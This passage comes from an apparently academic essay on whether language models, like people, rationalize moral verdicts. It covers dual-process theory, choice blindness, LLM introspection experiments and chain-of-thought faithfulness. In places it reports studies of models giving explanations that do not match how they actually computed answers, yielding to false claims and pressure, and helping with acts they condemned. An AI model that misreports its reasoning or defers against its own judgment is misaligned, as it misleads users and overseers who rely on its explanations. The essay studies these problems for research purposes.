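His case shows that such a separation can lead to a sincere and false explanation, but it doesn't show that the separation is necessary. P.S.'s speaking hemisphere also had no information about the snow. The pharmacist's adviser, by contrast, heard the caller say that reporting would feel disloyal, and the user's version of that remark is still in the text the model processes while it writes its explanation. Either may still lack information about how the remark affected the verdict.

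An experimenter could put a language model in P.S.'s position. One copy of the model would get the question with the disloyalty remark and answer "do not report". A second copy, with the same parameters, would then get the verdict, the question without the remark, and a request for reasons. It could write about clean records and quiet words, but it would have no information about the remark. This suggests that P.S. went wrong because information was missing, and that having two different machines matters only if it keeps information from the one that explains.

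### One network, two ways of answering

A model can answer with little intermediate text or after a long chain of thought. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) compares these with fast and slow human thinking. A single pass through the network is automatic and runs in one direction, like a quick intuition. But the text a model has already written can hold partial results, much as a notebook does for someone solving an equation.

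They tested the comparison on 150 new problems modelled on the bat-and-ball problem. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs a dollar more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40. A late version of GPT-3 usually answered in a few words. It got 5 percent of the problems right and gave the tempting wrong answer to 80 percent. Human participants got 38 percent right and gave the tempting answer to 55 percent.

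The researchers then added the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", and GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning every time. The tempting answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, but correct answers rose only to 28 percent. Most of the reasoning was bad, and other wrong answers rose from 15 to 43 percent. So the written steps changed how the model answered even when they didn't lead to the right answer, as one would expect if they helped produce the answer.

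Preventing newer models from writing out their reasoning had less effect. ChatGPT based on GPT-4 normally wrote out its steps and got 95 percent right. When told to give the shortest possible answer, it still got 88 percent right, though its share of tempting wrong answers rose from 0 to 10 percent. The GPT-3.5 version's share of correct answers did not change significantly. GPT-3 could also learn to answer well without written steps, going from no correct answers on problems of the bat-and-ball type to about 78 percent once the prompt included 30 solved examples.

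The fast way of answering can produce what the theory assigned to the slow one, as with the hurried first answers that De Neys describes in people. For premise 2, the results mean that one network can answer in two ways and that the difference affects the verdict, but not that the network contains two systems like a person's. Hagendorff and colleagues use words such as "intuition" for convenience and warn that models typically work in fundamentally different ways from people.

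These experiments are now dated. Users or programmers can often set how much reasoning a current reasoning model writes out. In their shopping experiment with six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Halimeh and colleagues used this setting as a stand-in for quick and careful thinking. They first confirmed that more reasoning improved the models' performance on a standard task for deliberate thinking. But people shift between quick and careful thinking depending on the situation, whereas training and the setting mostly determine how much a model reasons.

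The results also varied across models. More reasoning reduced the influence of preselected options mainly in each provider's larger model, and it increased the influence of other shoppers' choices mainly in the smaller ones. The average over the six models may therefore resemble the dual-process pattern more closely than some of the individual models do. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that behaviour typical of dual-process theory can appear in a system without the human mental architecture that the theory assumes. If so, such behaviour in people is weaker evidence of two separate systems than it may have seemed.

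A single generator can also give different kinds of moral reasons before and after its verdict. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed the moral reasoning that models wrote. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that a study with this aim found more deontological reasons in chains of thought, while explanations written after the verdict shifted towards reasons about consequences.

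In these models, reasons written before the verdict tend to appeal to duty, while those written afterwards tend to appeal to consequences. Greene's account of people would lead us to expect the opposite, since it holds that deontological reasons mostly defend a judgment already made. A model may have two ways of handling moral questions, neither of which matches one of Greene's.

The parallel is also loose on effort. Deliberation tires people and takes attention away from other tasks, but a language model sends every token through the same layers, whether the token belongs to a one-word answer or the fortieth line of an argument. A long chain of thought takes more computation only because it has more tokens. It is a series of steps of one kind, each able to use the results of earlier steps, so it doesn't supply a second process if "two processes" means two kinds of step. But such a series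 can turn wrong answers into right ones, so it could plausibly also produce a quick verdict and a separate defence.

### Sun: a model is only the intuitive half

In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024), the cognitive scientist Ron Sun argues that language models correspond to the implicit side of the human mind, which includes intuition and instinct. Like human intuition, they work by association and similarity, pick up statistical patterns from repeated experience and don't usually follow strict rules. People also have explicit thinking, in which they apply rules deliberately and can keep track of what they are doing, and Sun thinks models lack most of this. He would therefore not accept that a longer text gives the model a second process.

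Sun distinguishes implicit from explicit processes by how they represent things, not by how fast they run. Implicit processes spread information over many units of a network, while explicit ones work with symbols and precise rules. A chain of thought that takes ten minutes could therefore still be intuition. On this view, the pharmacist's adviser can use explicit reasoning to examine her first reaction, while the model can only follow its first reaction with more reactions.

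If Sun is right, premise 2 is true in the sense that matters for dual-process theory. But his evidence that models reasoned badly, for example by choosing the answer that shared the most words with the question, predates reasoning models. He allowed at the time that larger models might eventually manage full symbolic reasoning. Halimeh and colleagues note that reasoning models are generally more accurate on complex tasks, so Sun's claim about what models can't do needs new support.

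He also argued that designers shouldn't put all symbolic processing into a language model even if they could. A separate symbolic system would be easier to inspect and control. It could also provide abilities that people have and models, in his view, lack, such as monitoring one's own thinking and learning something new properly from one example. He meant this partly as an answer to the suggestion that both kinds of process could exist within one model. But his point about inspection and control is advice about what to build, so it gives no information about what a trained network already contains.

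Sun's defence of the first half of his position, that models have intuition, raises a further difficulty. He answers the objection that models only behave as if they had intuition by arguing that a system which shows intuitive behaviour over a reasonably broad range probably has it. The same test would presumably apply to deliberate thinking. A model that planned, checked its steps and corrected its errors over a broad range of problems would then have an explicit process too, whatever its parts look like. Rejecting that conclusion requires a stricter test, which would also put the models' intuition in doubt.

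### One process in people

Premise 1 is also open to doubt, because some psychologists deny that human judgment comes from two kinds of process. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules of the form "if this, then that", and that the same rule can be used intuitively or deliberately. For example, a pharmacist with thirty years' experience may apply the rule "if nobody was harmed, keep it between colleagues" without noticing, while a trainee may apply it slowly after reading about it. In their view, which rule a person uses depends on what the person remembers, how much attention they have and how well the rule suits the situation, and this doesn't require two systems.

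Critics answer that almost any behaviour fits some rule, so saying that both kinds of judgment follow rules may not explain much. The patient studies behind Greene's account are also a problem for the single-process view, because damage to different brain regions pushed moral verdicts in opposite directions. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer could reply that damage may change which rules a person uses even if there is only one kind of rule use.

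Even if they are right about people, people can still rationalize. When the caller asks the adviser "why?", the adviser faces a new question and may use a new rule to answer it, perhaps that a clean record is a respectable reason for leniency. That rule may not be the one that led to her verdict. A single kind of process, applied first to the case and then to the request for reasons, can therefore give false reasons without a second system to invent them.

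Moral dumbfounding can also be explained without a special moral intuition. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* treats a moral judgment as putting an act into a learned category, such as "morally wrong". People often discuss lying or breaking promises, so they learn reasons along with the category. They rarely discuss incest. Someone calls it wrong, perhaps with an expression of disgust, and changes the subject. When a petition to legalize it reached a committee of the Scottish parliament, the members dismissed it without discussion. People can therefore become very sure that an act belongs in the category without learning why, so they have no reasons ready when an interviewer asks for them.

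*Just wrong?*, which looked for dumbfounding outside Western countries, infers that any habitual classification, moral or not, could leave people without reasons for it. It also suggests that people usually rationalize well enough to avoid this embarrassment. On this account, the verdict and the missing reasons both come from ordinary learning. A language model learns from text in which people condemn some acts briefly and argue about others at length, so it could in principle acquire a similar imbalance. It is less clear that the model would run out of reasons, because its training text also contains many people's reasons.

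*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes human decisions as pattern completion, in which the brain samples a likely continuation of a sequence of earlier states, the way a language model continues a text. A person deciding what to do in effect answers three questions: "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" In the computer version of the theory, a language model answers these questions in order, and its first two answers go into the prompt for the third.

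The theory also includes a memory and what the researchers call a global workspace, a temporary assembly of whatever matters for the present decision. It contains recalled memories, then current perceptions, then the action the person is about to take. In the adviser's case, the assembly might begin with an error of her own from her first year, continue with the caller's worried voice and his word "disloyal", and end with "Leave it, and have a quiet word." If he then asks why, her advice and his question become part of the next assembly, and the same operation can complete it with a reason. (This last step extends the theory from her decision to her explanation.)

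If people worked like this, a shared generator could not make model explanation different in kind. But the theory is poor evidence that they do. Leibo and colleagues deliberately treat humans like AI systems and AI systems like humans, so they assume the likeness rather than discover it. They also say that they aren't describing how humans "really are", and that a theory should be judged by its usefulness. Their theory also includes a slower way of deciding, in which a person simulates possible futures and other people's thoughts. They think it seldom takes over from automatic judgment, but they expect it to help in unfamiliar situations with a lot at stake, and reporting a colleague could well be one.

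The theory coherently describes a person who uses one operation both to reach verdicts and to explain them, and whose explanations can still be wrong. According to Premise 1, such a person couldn't rationalize. Nothing in the definition of rationalization supports that, since the definition is about whether the stated reasons produced the verdict.

### Taboo stories for language models

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tests the likeness by giving GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 the kind of stories that made Haidt's account famous, in which someone breaks a taboo but harms nobody. The models judged the acts much as people do, though somewhat more leniently, and were less likely to say the acts should be prevented. Their ratings of how wrong an act was followed their ratings of how bothersome it was, not how harmful. Haidt and his colleagues found the same pattern in their interviews in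 Brazil and the United States.

This is a functional match. When a person says "it would bother me," they are describing a feeling, and Haidt claims that the feeling comes first and leads to the verdict. A model's bother rating is more generated text. In the text models learn from, people who call an act disgusting often also call it wrong, even when they concede that it hurt nobody. A network that had learned these associations could reproduce the human pattern without anything inside it that resembles being bothered. The study concludes from its result that the pattern can arise from language alone.

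The ratings also can't establish what causes what. Bother and wrongness would correlate if something like disgust produced the verdict, if the verdict produced the bother rating, or if some feature of the story produced both. To show a mechanistic match, researchers would have to find whatever inside the network corresponds to being bothered, change it while keeping the story the same, and check whether the verdict changes. They would also need to know that the human verdict depends on a feeling in the same way, which psychologists still dispute.

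Even when a model's moral ratings correlate closely with people's, the ratings themselves can differ widely. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared 940 people's ratings of 60 situations with those of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the late version of GPT-3 that did badly on the bat-and-ball problems. The models' ratings rose and fell with the human averages, but in 52 of the 60 situations they were clearly higher or lower.

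In the taboo study's other experiment, GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped when someone directly asked for help carrying them out. It always refused in a control story where the person openly stated a malicious purpose. So GPT-5 helped with acts it condemned mostly when there was no harm.

Other studies have found related gaps. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models using Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment up to general principles. Some models chose actions typical of a low stage and justified them with reasons typical of a high one. Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu tested Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek on hard ethical tradeoffs. Harvard's Ash Center reports that the models described themselves as conflicted and then made sweeping, decisive choices.

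In a human patient, a gap like GPT-5's might lead a psychologist to infer two systems, one for judging and one for acting. But a single network produced both the condemnation, when asked about right and wrong, and the help, when asked for assistance. Either such gaps are not reliable evidence of separate systems, or one network can contain something that deserves to be called two systems. Either possibility weakens the one-process argument.

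The gap between judging and acting also need not come from the shared generator. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas in which a user asks a model to do something ethically doubtful. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24 percent of the requests that would violate a deontological principle, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused, with little moral reflection. All these models generate text token by token, so the large differences between them are much more likely to come from how their developers trained them.

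### What follows from the shared generator

When one model writes an ordinary reply, the same generator produces the verdict and the explanation, with access to the question throughout. P.S.'s left hemisphere, by contrast, explained the choice of the shovel without having seen what prompted it. If the model's explanation omits the disloyalty remark, the reason can't be that the model lacked access to the remark. Comparisons with split-brain patients therefore suit a system in which one model decides and another explains from partial information, but not a chatbot that explains its own reply. They are hardly a better fit for the retired pharmacist, whose two hemispheres are connected.

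Evidence that separate systems produce people's verdicts and reasons is not evidence that the same is true of models. The attention task that Haidt and Björklund used made it harder for people to find reasons but did not change their verdicts. There is no reason to expect the same result from a model just because it writes verdicts and reasons at different points. An experimenter would have to show that something interferes with the model's reasons without changing its verdicts.

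Researchers have not settled how many processes operate inside the network. Different groups of parameters could be mainly responsible for verdicts and for explanations, even though one training procedure shaped them all. A brain is also one connected network, and psychologists don't treat that as settling how many kinds of thinking it supports. Researchers can damage parts of a language model far more freely than parts of a person's brain. Such damage might remove the model's ability to justify a verdict while leaving the verdict unchanged, or it might always affect both.

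Rationalization requires less than premise 1 does, only a verdict and some reasons that did not produce it, and one generator can write both. The order of the text doesn't show whether the stated reasons produced the verdict. If a model writes "do not report" and then mentions the colleague's clean record, the sentence about the record came too late to affect the verdict, but the record itself may have influenced it, because it was in the question from the start.

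## What the explainer can know about the cause of the verdict

If the retired pharmacist correctly says that the colleague's clean record swayed her, she may have some inside knowledge of what moved her, or she may have guessed that a clean record makes people lenient. A stranger with a transcript of the call could make the same guess without knowing anything about her mind.

### Nisbett and Wilson: explaining yourself like a stranger

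Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people who explain their own judgments are mostly guessing like the stranger. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by took part in what looked like a consumer survey. An interviewer showed them four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look. (The researchers hadn't planned this. They had been trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments.)

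According to Nisbett and Wilson, when people are asked why they made a choice, they consider what would plausibly lead to such a choice instead of inspecting the process that led to theirs. They draw the answer from general theories about causes that other people also hold.

Another of their experiments is better evidence for this. They gave 152 students a passage from a novel in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without the description of the baby's messy crib, and leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Those who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the students who had read it were no more accurate than those who only imagined reading it.

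On this account, people are sometimes right about causes, but only when the real cause is easy to notice and seems like a plausible cause of the effect. The clean record meets both conditions, but the caller's remark about disloyalty probably meets neither, since he makes it in passing and the adviser wouldn't expect it to settle a professional question.

She might remember the remark. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and then asked them, among other things, to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the rate of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide." When asked directly, about a third conceded an influence, but for some words far more students conceded it than the pairs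 could have influenced. So people can remember a cause without knowing its effect, and their admitting to an influence doesn't show that they detected it.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that a student's liking for the Tide box may have mattered more than the word pairs did, and that some passers-by may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) includes the further objection that position may not have been the cause. People may have compared the stockings from left to right and moved on to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. Someone who did this and said "this pair seemed at least as good as the others" would have been close to the truth. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues more generally that sceptics about the stockings case have mistaken what introspection is supposed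 to be about.

### Choice blindness

If people work out their reasons from the choice they think they made, they should be able to explain a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) noted in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's widely cited experiments. They used a magic trick in their own. The experimenter showed participants two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph. In the first study, 120 participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at once, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

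In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) applied the trick to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half the participants rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news. Some statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to it and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now saw their mark next to a statement that it should be permitted.

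The interviewer asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them, but two of the three had been reversed. Participants noticed the reversal at once in about a third of the trials with principles and about half of those with current issues, and 69 percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged which side each explanation supported. Counting only unanimous judgments, 53 percent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants with stronger opinions noticed more often, but they still missed 31 percent of the reversals when their original answers were at the ends of the scale.

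Many participants in the experiment lost track even of their verdict, which ought to be easier to know than its cause. But the experiment doesn't show where people's reasons come from when nobody has tampered with the survey. Those who noticed the change usually said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Others may have trusted the survey form over a faint memory, which would be sensible in ordinary life.

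The experiment is also a problem for Haidt. The fluent arguments fit his claim that people use reasoning to defend verdicts they reached some other way. But as Hall and colleagues point out, people with strong moral intuitions about these issues should have felt that the reversed statements were wrong. Haidt could answer that intuitions about government surveillance are weaker than those about incest.

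Johansson and colleagues also argued that people make up their reasons even when there is no swap. They compared explanations of real and swapped choices and found no significant differences in certainty, emotion or specific detail. But a true account and an invented one can sound alike, so this is only suggestive. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides some evidence against their claim. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses, and they noticed only 9 percent of 200 swaps. Some of the people who noticed nothing still gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, so their explanations apparently still reflected something of the real choice.

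### Guided introspection

Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people might do better if an experimenter coached them in introspection or interrupted them at the right moment. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tried coaching in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*. They repeated the experiment with the faces, but after one of the three swapped choices the interviewer returned the photograph face down. The interviewer then helped the participant go back to the moment of choosing by asking what they had seen, heard and felt, and brought them back to it whenever they drifted into general justifications. Participants detected the swap in 80 percent of cases with this help, but without it they did about as badly as participants in the original studies.

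Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people usually don't know how they decide but can find out by doing specific things that take practice. However, the high detection rate measures how often participants noticed the wrong photograph, not whether they knew how they had decided. In the guided trials, participants described their choice before they saw the wrong photograph, whereas in the others they had it in front of them from the start. The interview may therefore have protected a memory that the photograph would otherwise have displaced. Someone who remembers the face they chose, and even what they were looking at, may still be wrong about why they chose it.

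A similar interview might help the adviser recall that she tensed up when the caller said "disloyal". That would be real information about her state of mind, but only comparing the two sets of calls can show how much the remark raised her rate of "do not report".

### What later tokens can read

A chatbot that explains its verdict later has some access to the computation behind it, through a mechanism called attention. People often say it has none, because it keeps only the text it has written, and conclude that its position is much worse than a person's. They are right that only the text carries over between questions, which is why programs that use a model commonly send it the whole conversation again each time.

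Take a network with 40 layers (the number is only for illustration). At each token, every layer computes an internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and the next layer takes that state as input. Attention also lets a layer use information from earlier tokens. From the state at each token, the layer computes a key, which marks roughly what kind of information is there, and a value, which carries the information. For the current token it also computes a query and compares this with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better the match with token i, the larger that token's weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. With v₁, v₂ and so on as the values and t as the current token, the layer then takes in the weighted sum

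w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ... + wₜvₜ

In the earlier reply that begins "She should", the random draw might pick "not". The model computed the probabilities for that draw at the token "should". A hundred tokens later, when the model is writing its explanation, layer 20 can still use a value computed from layer 19's output at "should", and layer 40 can use one computed from layer 39's output there. Later text cannot change these values, because the computation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the software has deleted them, running the same network on the same text produces them again, apart from small rounding differences.

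The explainer cannot access the output of layer 40 at "should", because there is no higher layer to read it and it was used only to produce the probabilities. Nor can it access the random draw, which happened outside the network and returned only its result, the word "not". The explainer can access what layer 39 computed at "should", but only from layer 40 of a later pass, which leaves almost no processing before the next token.

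A later explanation can therefore draw on the states that made "not" fairly likely, including any trace of the remark about disloyalty. It might in principle include the fact that the decision was close. But it can't draw on anything in the network to explain why this run produced "not" when another run on the same text would have produced "report", because the two runs differed only in the random draw.

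*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. The models made no secret choice, since every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, yet their later answers were spread over the ten options. Whichever answer appeared, the models' explanations then supported it. An explanation can thus support a choice that did not exist until the answer was sampled. The models could also report a reason that was really there, as they did when the experimenters put a particular secret choice and a reason for it into the context beforehand.

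### When the context changes

The argument from attention assumes that the verdict and everything before it are still in the context. Some chat systems remove the chain of thought before the user's next question. If the user then asks "why?", the network computes its states from a text in which the verdict directly follows the original question, and those are not the states that produced the verdict. For instance, if reasoning in the chain of thought had changed the verdict from reporting a colleague to not reporting them, the model would have to explain the verdict without that reasoning.

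The opposite problem arises when someone else has written the verdict. Suppose an experimenter inserts "Do not report" as the model's reply to a case where the model would almost always have said "Report". The model can still explain the inserted reply, but its states just before that reply make "Report" more likely. A model that could detect this mismatch would have an advantage over the participants in the moral survey, who often failed to notice that an opinion wasn't theirs.

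Wu tried a simpler version on 15 models. Each model chose the better of two responses and gave its reasons, and the experimenter then thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine of the models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 percent. But when the first reply contained only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four of the models. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

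Wu infers that some models detect the switch by matching it against their written reasons, without really monitoring themselves. The test was easier than the one in the park, though, because the model could still read its true choice in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 often contradicted this visible text, which looks more like deference than a failure of memory. In another condition, the experimenter described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent.

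How a model treats an answer can also depend on who the context says gave it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models were biased towards sticking with their earlier answers. The bias largely disappeared when the experimenters said that the answer came from another model. So a model may treat a verdict as its own simply because the conversation presents it that way.

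The closest counterpart to choice blindness is an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). The experimenter put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. The experimenter then repeated the test, but also added the pattern of internal activity that represents bread to the model's states at tokens before the word. This time the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it.

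This is direct evidence that a later answer can depend on earlier internal states, since the visible text was the same in both versions. It also shows how the check can be made to give the wrong result. An irrelevant word is an easy case, whereas in the pharmacist example the network gives both verdicts a substantial probability, so the earlier states might not clearly count against either.

### Available information that goes unused

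A model may have access to its earlier states without using them in its explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit from 6 and 9, and the two together gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

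This closely resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found. The model gave the explanation anyone would give for adding two numbers, but that explanation was wrong about how the model had added them. One could object that "how did you do it?" can also be a request for a method, in which case the answer was helpful. A person who sees at once that the sum is 95 might also talk about carrying the 1.

The traced route is also somewhat uncertain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that researchers trace such routes in a substitute network trained to imitate the original. They can then test a route by changing a feature and observing what the original model does. In another example from the same research, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for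 California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Such tests make the method much more trustworthy than a model's own description, but they don't guarantee that every step in the substitute exists in the original.

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, found that models' descriptions of their own states can also match what anyone would expect from the surrounding wording. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission. With each action they rated their discomfort from 1 to 7. After using a tool that was described as restoring their "equilibrium" but did nothing for the task, they lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. The description alone was enough to produce the effect. The ratings might still have been accurate, as Szeider notes, if the description changed some internal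 state that they reflected, but they didn't indicate how the task was going.

Experimenters have tested whether a model can report an internal state at all by inserting one. Lindsey added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. The models also added details that may have come from the wording of the question, such as a claim that the thought felt unusually intense.

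*Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether models can report a concept injected earlier, which is closer to explaining a past verdict. The models had to pick the concept out of nine, so perfect identification would carry about 3.17 bits of information. Their internal and written responses carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits in the 24 conditions tested. Because this information was about which concept had been injected, a vague signal that something was wrong couldn't have produced it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues instead that detection does not depend on the content of the injected thought. Both papers could be partly right if a model sometimes detects an injected concept without being able to identify it.

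*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a more discouraging case. The experimenters injected a state representing pain, and it changed the model's behaviour. They could still detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, only one of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than the matched controls did, and the excess was 2.2 percentage points. Similarly, a model might contain information about a cue that shifted its moral verdict, and be capable of reporting it, but still not do so when asked.

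### Does the model know more than an outsider?

The students who had not read about the messy crib predicted its effect as well as those who had. Researchers can set up the same comparison between models. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, says that a model has privileged access to itself if it can explain itself more accurately than a second model can. In this comparison, the second model has equal training and computing resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. Without the second model, accurate explanations might show only that the behaviour was easy to predict.

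Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether an answer would favour short-term or long-term gain. They then trained other models to make the same predictions from records of the first models' behaviour. The first models still predicted their own answers better than the other models did, which suggests that they used information the records did not contain. The advantage held for simple tasks but disappeared for harder ones, such as predicting features of a longer story.

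Song, Hu and Mahowald reached the opposite result in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences and words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

The two results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training. Li reports that, after training, her group's models also showed privileged access in three kinds of explanation of their own computations. She doubts that ordinary training will produce every kind of self-knowledge. In her example, a user's suggestion influences a model's diagnosis, and a model with accurate self-knowledge would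 report that influence. This is very close to the pharmacist's case, but none of these experiments tested whether a model can detect such an influence on its moral verdicts.

### What silence about a cause can show

Eftekharizadeh (September 2026) argues that the 68 rationales that leave out the remark about disloyalty can't show that the explaining computation never used it. The text would look the same whether the computation rebuilt a plausible story from the verdict alone or used the remark without naming it. In the second case, the remark could, for example, make the explanation more likely to discuss the clean record.

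Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the internal representations of the models that he had given an expert's false hint. If an explanation uses the hint, changing the model's representation of which answer the expert chose should change the explanation to match, even if the model's own answer stays the same. But any large enough change to a network's activity can alter its output, so he compared each effect with that of a control change that lacked this information.

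Most of the apparent use of the hint in his strongest result was a general effect of interfering with the network. He found a direction in one model's internal activity that predicted the hinted option very accurately, and changing the activity along it clearly affected the explanation pass. But when he repeated the procedure with the hint labels scrambled, so that the resulting direction could not represent the real hint, that direction produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect.

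In the three main models, none of the methods passed its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activity by different amounts, so the comparison was unfair. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests did not establish that the explanations use the hint. The explanations might have used it through a route he didn't test.

Describing an internal state in plain English doesn't establish whether it influenced the verdict. In the method that Šekrst and Geld examine, one network describes an internal state in words and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. A description can contain enough information to rebuild the state and still be wrong about what the state does. For example, "the user wants the colleague protected" might be enough to rebuild a state that only represented the user sounding upset. To know whether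 the state influenced the verdict, someone would have to change the state and see whether the verdict changed.

### The parity argument

People who defend model explanations often point out that humans can't observe the mechanism behind their own judgments either. The adviser can't observe her neurons, and the participants in the moral survey explained opinions they had never held. Defenders argue that if we accept reasons from people in this position, we have no grounds for rejecting reasons from models.

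The argument works against Sarkar's standard, which requires an explanation to describe the mechanism. But someone can know what caused their verdict without knowing how it did so. The adviser can notice that she changed her mind when the caller said "disloyal" without knowing any neuroscience. What matters is whether what she says about the remark depends on how it affected her.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a model's report as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In their first example, which doesn't meet this condition, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and said that it had read the lines aloud several times while revising, which it can't do. Comșa and Shanahan think the most plausible explanation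 is that the model imitated human writers' accounts of their work.

They accept a second example, which concerns temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a low temperature, Gemini correctly inferred from the consistency of its recent replies that its temperature was low. (Given the same question at a high temperature, it answered incorrectly.) The temperature affected the replies, which in turn affected the estimate, so the estimate was causally linked to the temperature. But anyone else could have drawn the same conclusion from the same replies. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a stricter definition that excludes inferences from earlier output, and *Latent Introspection* also requires information that outsiders lack.

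The stricter requirement suits the pharmacist's case better. A model that rereads its reply and notices that it mostly defends the colleague may correctly suspect a bias. The user could have noticed that too, but can't see whether the remark about disloyalty caused the bias.

The causal condition is hard for people to meet too. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, even a correct statement such as "the clean record swayed me" usually comes from a general theory that happens to fit. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* sets a similar requirement that an explanation be coherent, correct, and properly linked to the action it explains, which many human rationales would not meet.

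So the parity between people and models is narrower than claimed. Results from the guided interviews and the injected concepts suggest that both can sometimes report on their own states. But there is no good evidence, for either, that ordinary questioning reveals how much a particular cue influenced a moral verdict. The difficulty may have a different source in each case. The adviser's memory of the call can fade or change, while the model's earlier states stay unchanged for as long as the context does. Training might therefore teach a model to make better use of those states, and Binder's and Li's results give some reason to expect this in simple cases.

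An experimenter could test whether a model's explanation tells the user more than an outsider could. They could show a second model the pharmacist's question and the reply, and ask it to estimate how much the remark about disloyalty had mattered. If, across many such cases, the first model's estimates were no closer to the measured effects than the second model's, its explanation would tell the user nothing that an outsider couldn't. The retired pharmacist could take the same test against a colleague who had only read the transcripts.

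## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A chain of thought comes before the verdict, but the verdict may not depend on it. Someone who has already decided to take a job can still list the pros and cons before announcing the decision, but the list will have had no effect on what they decided.

Suppose the model in the pharmacist case reads the remark about disloyalty, writes three sentences about the colleague's clean record, and then advises against reporting. The remark may have led the model to write about the clean record, and those sentences may then have produced the verdict:

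remark → reasons → verdict

Or the remark may have made the network favour "do not report" from the start, so that it produced both the verdict and some reasons to go with it:

reasons ← remark → verdict

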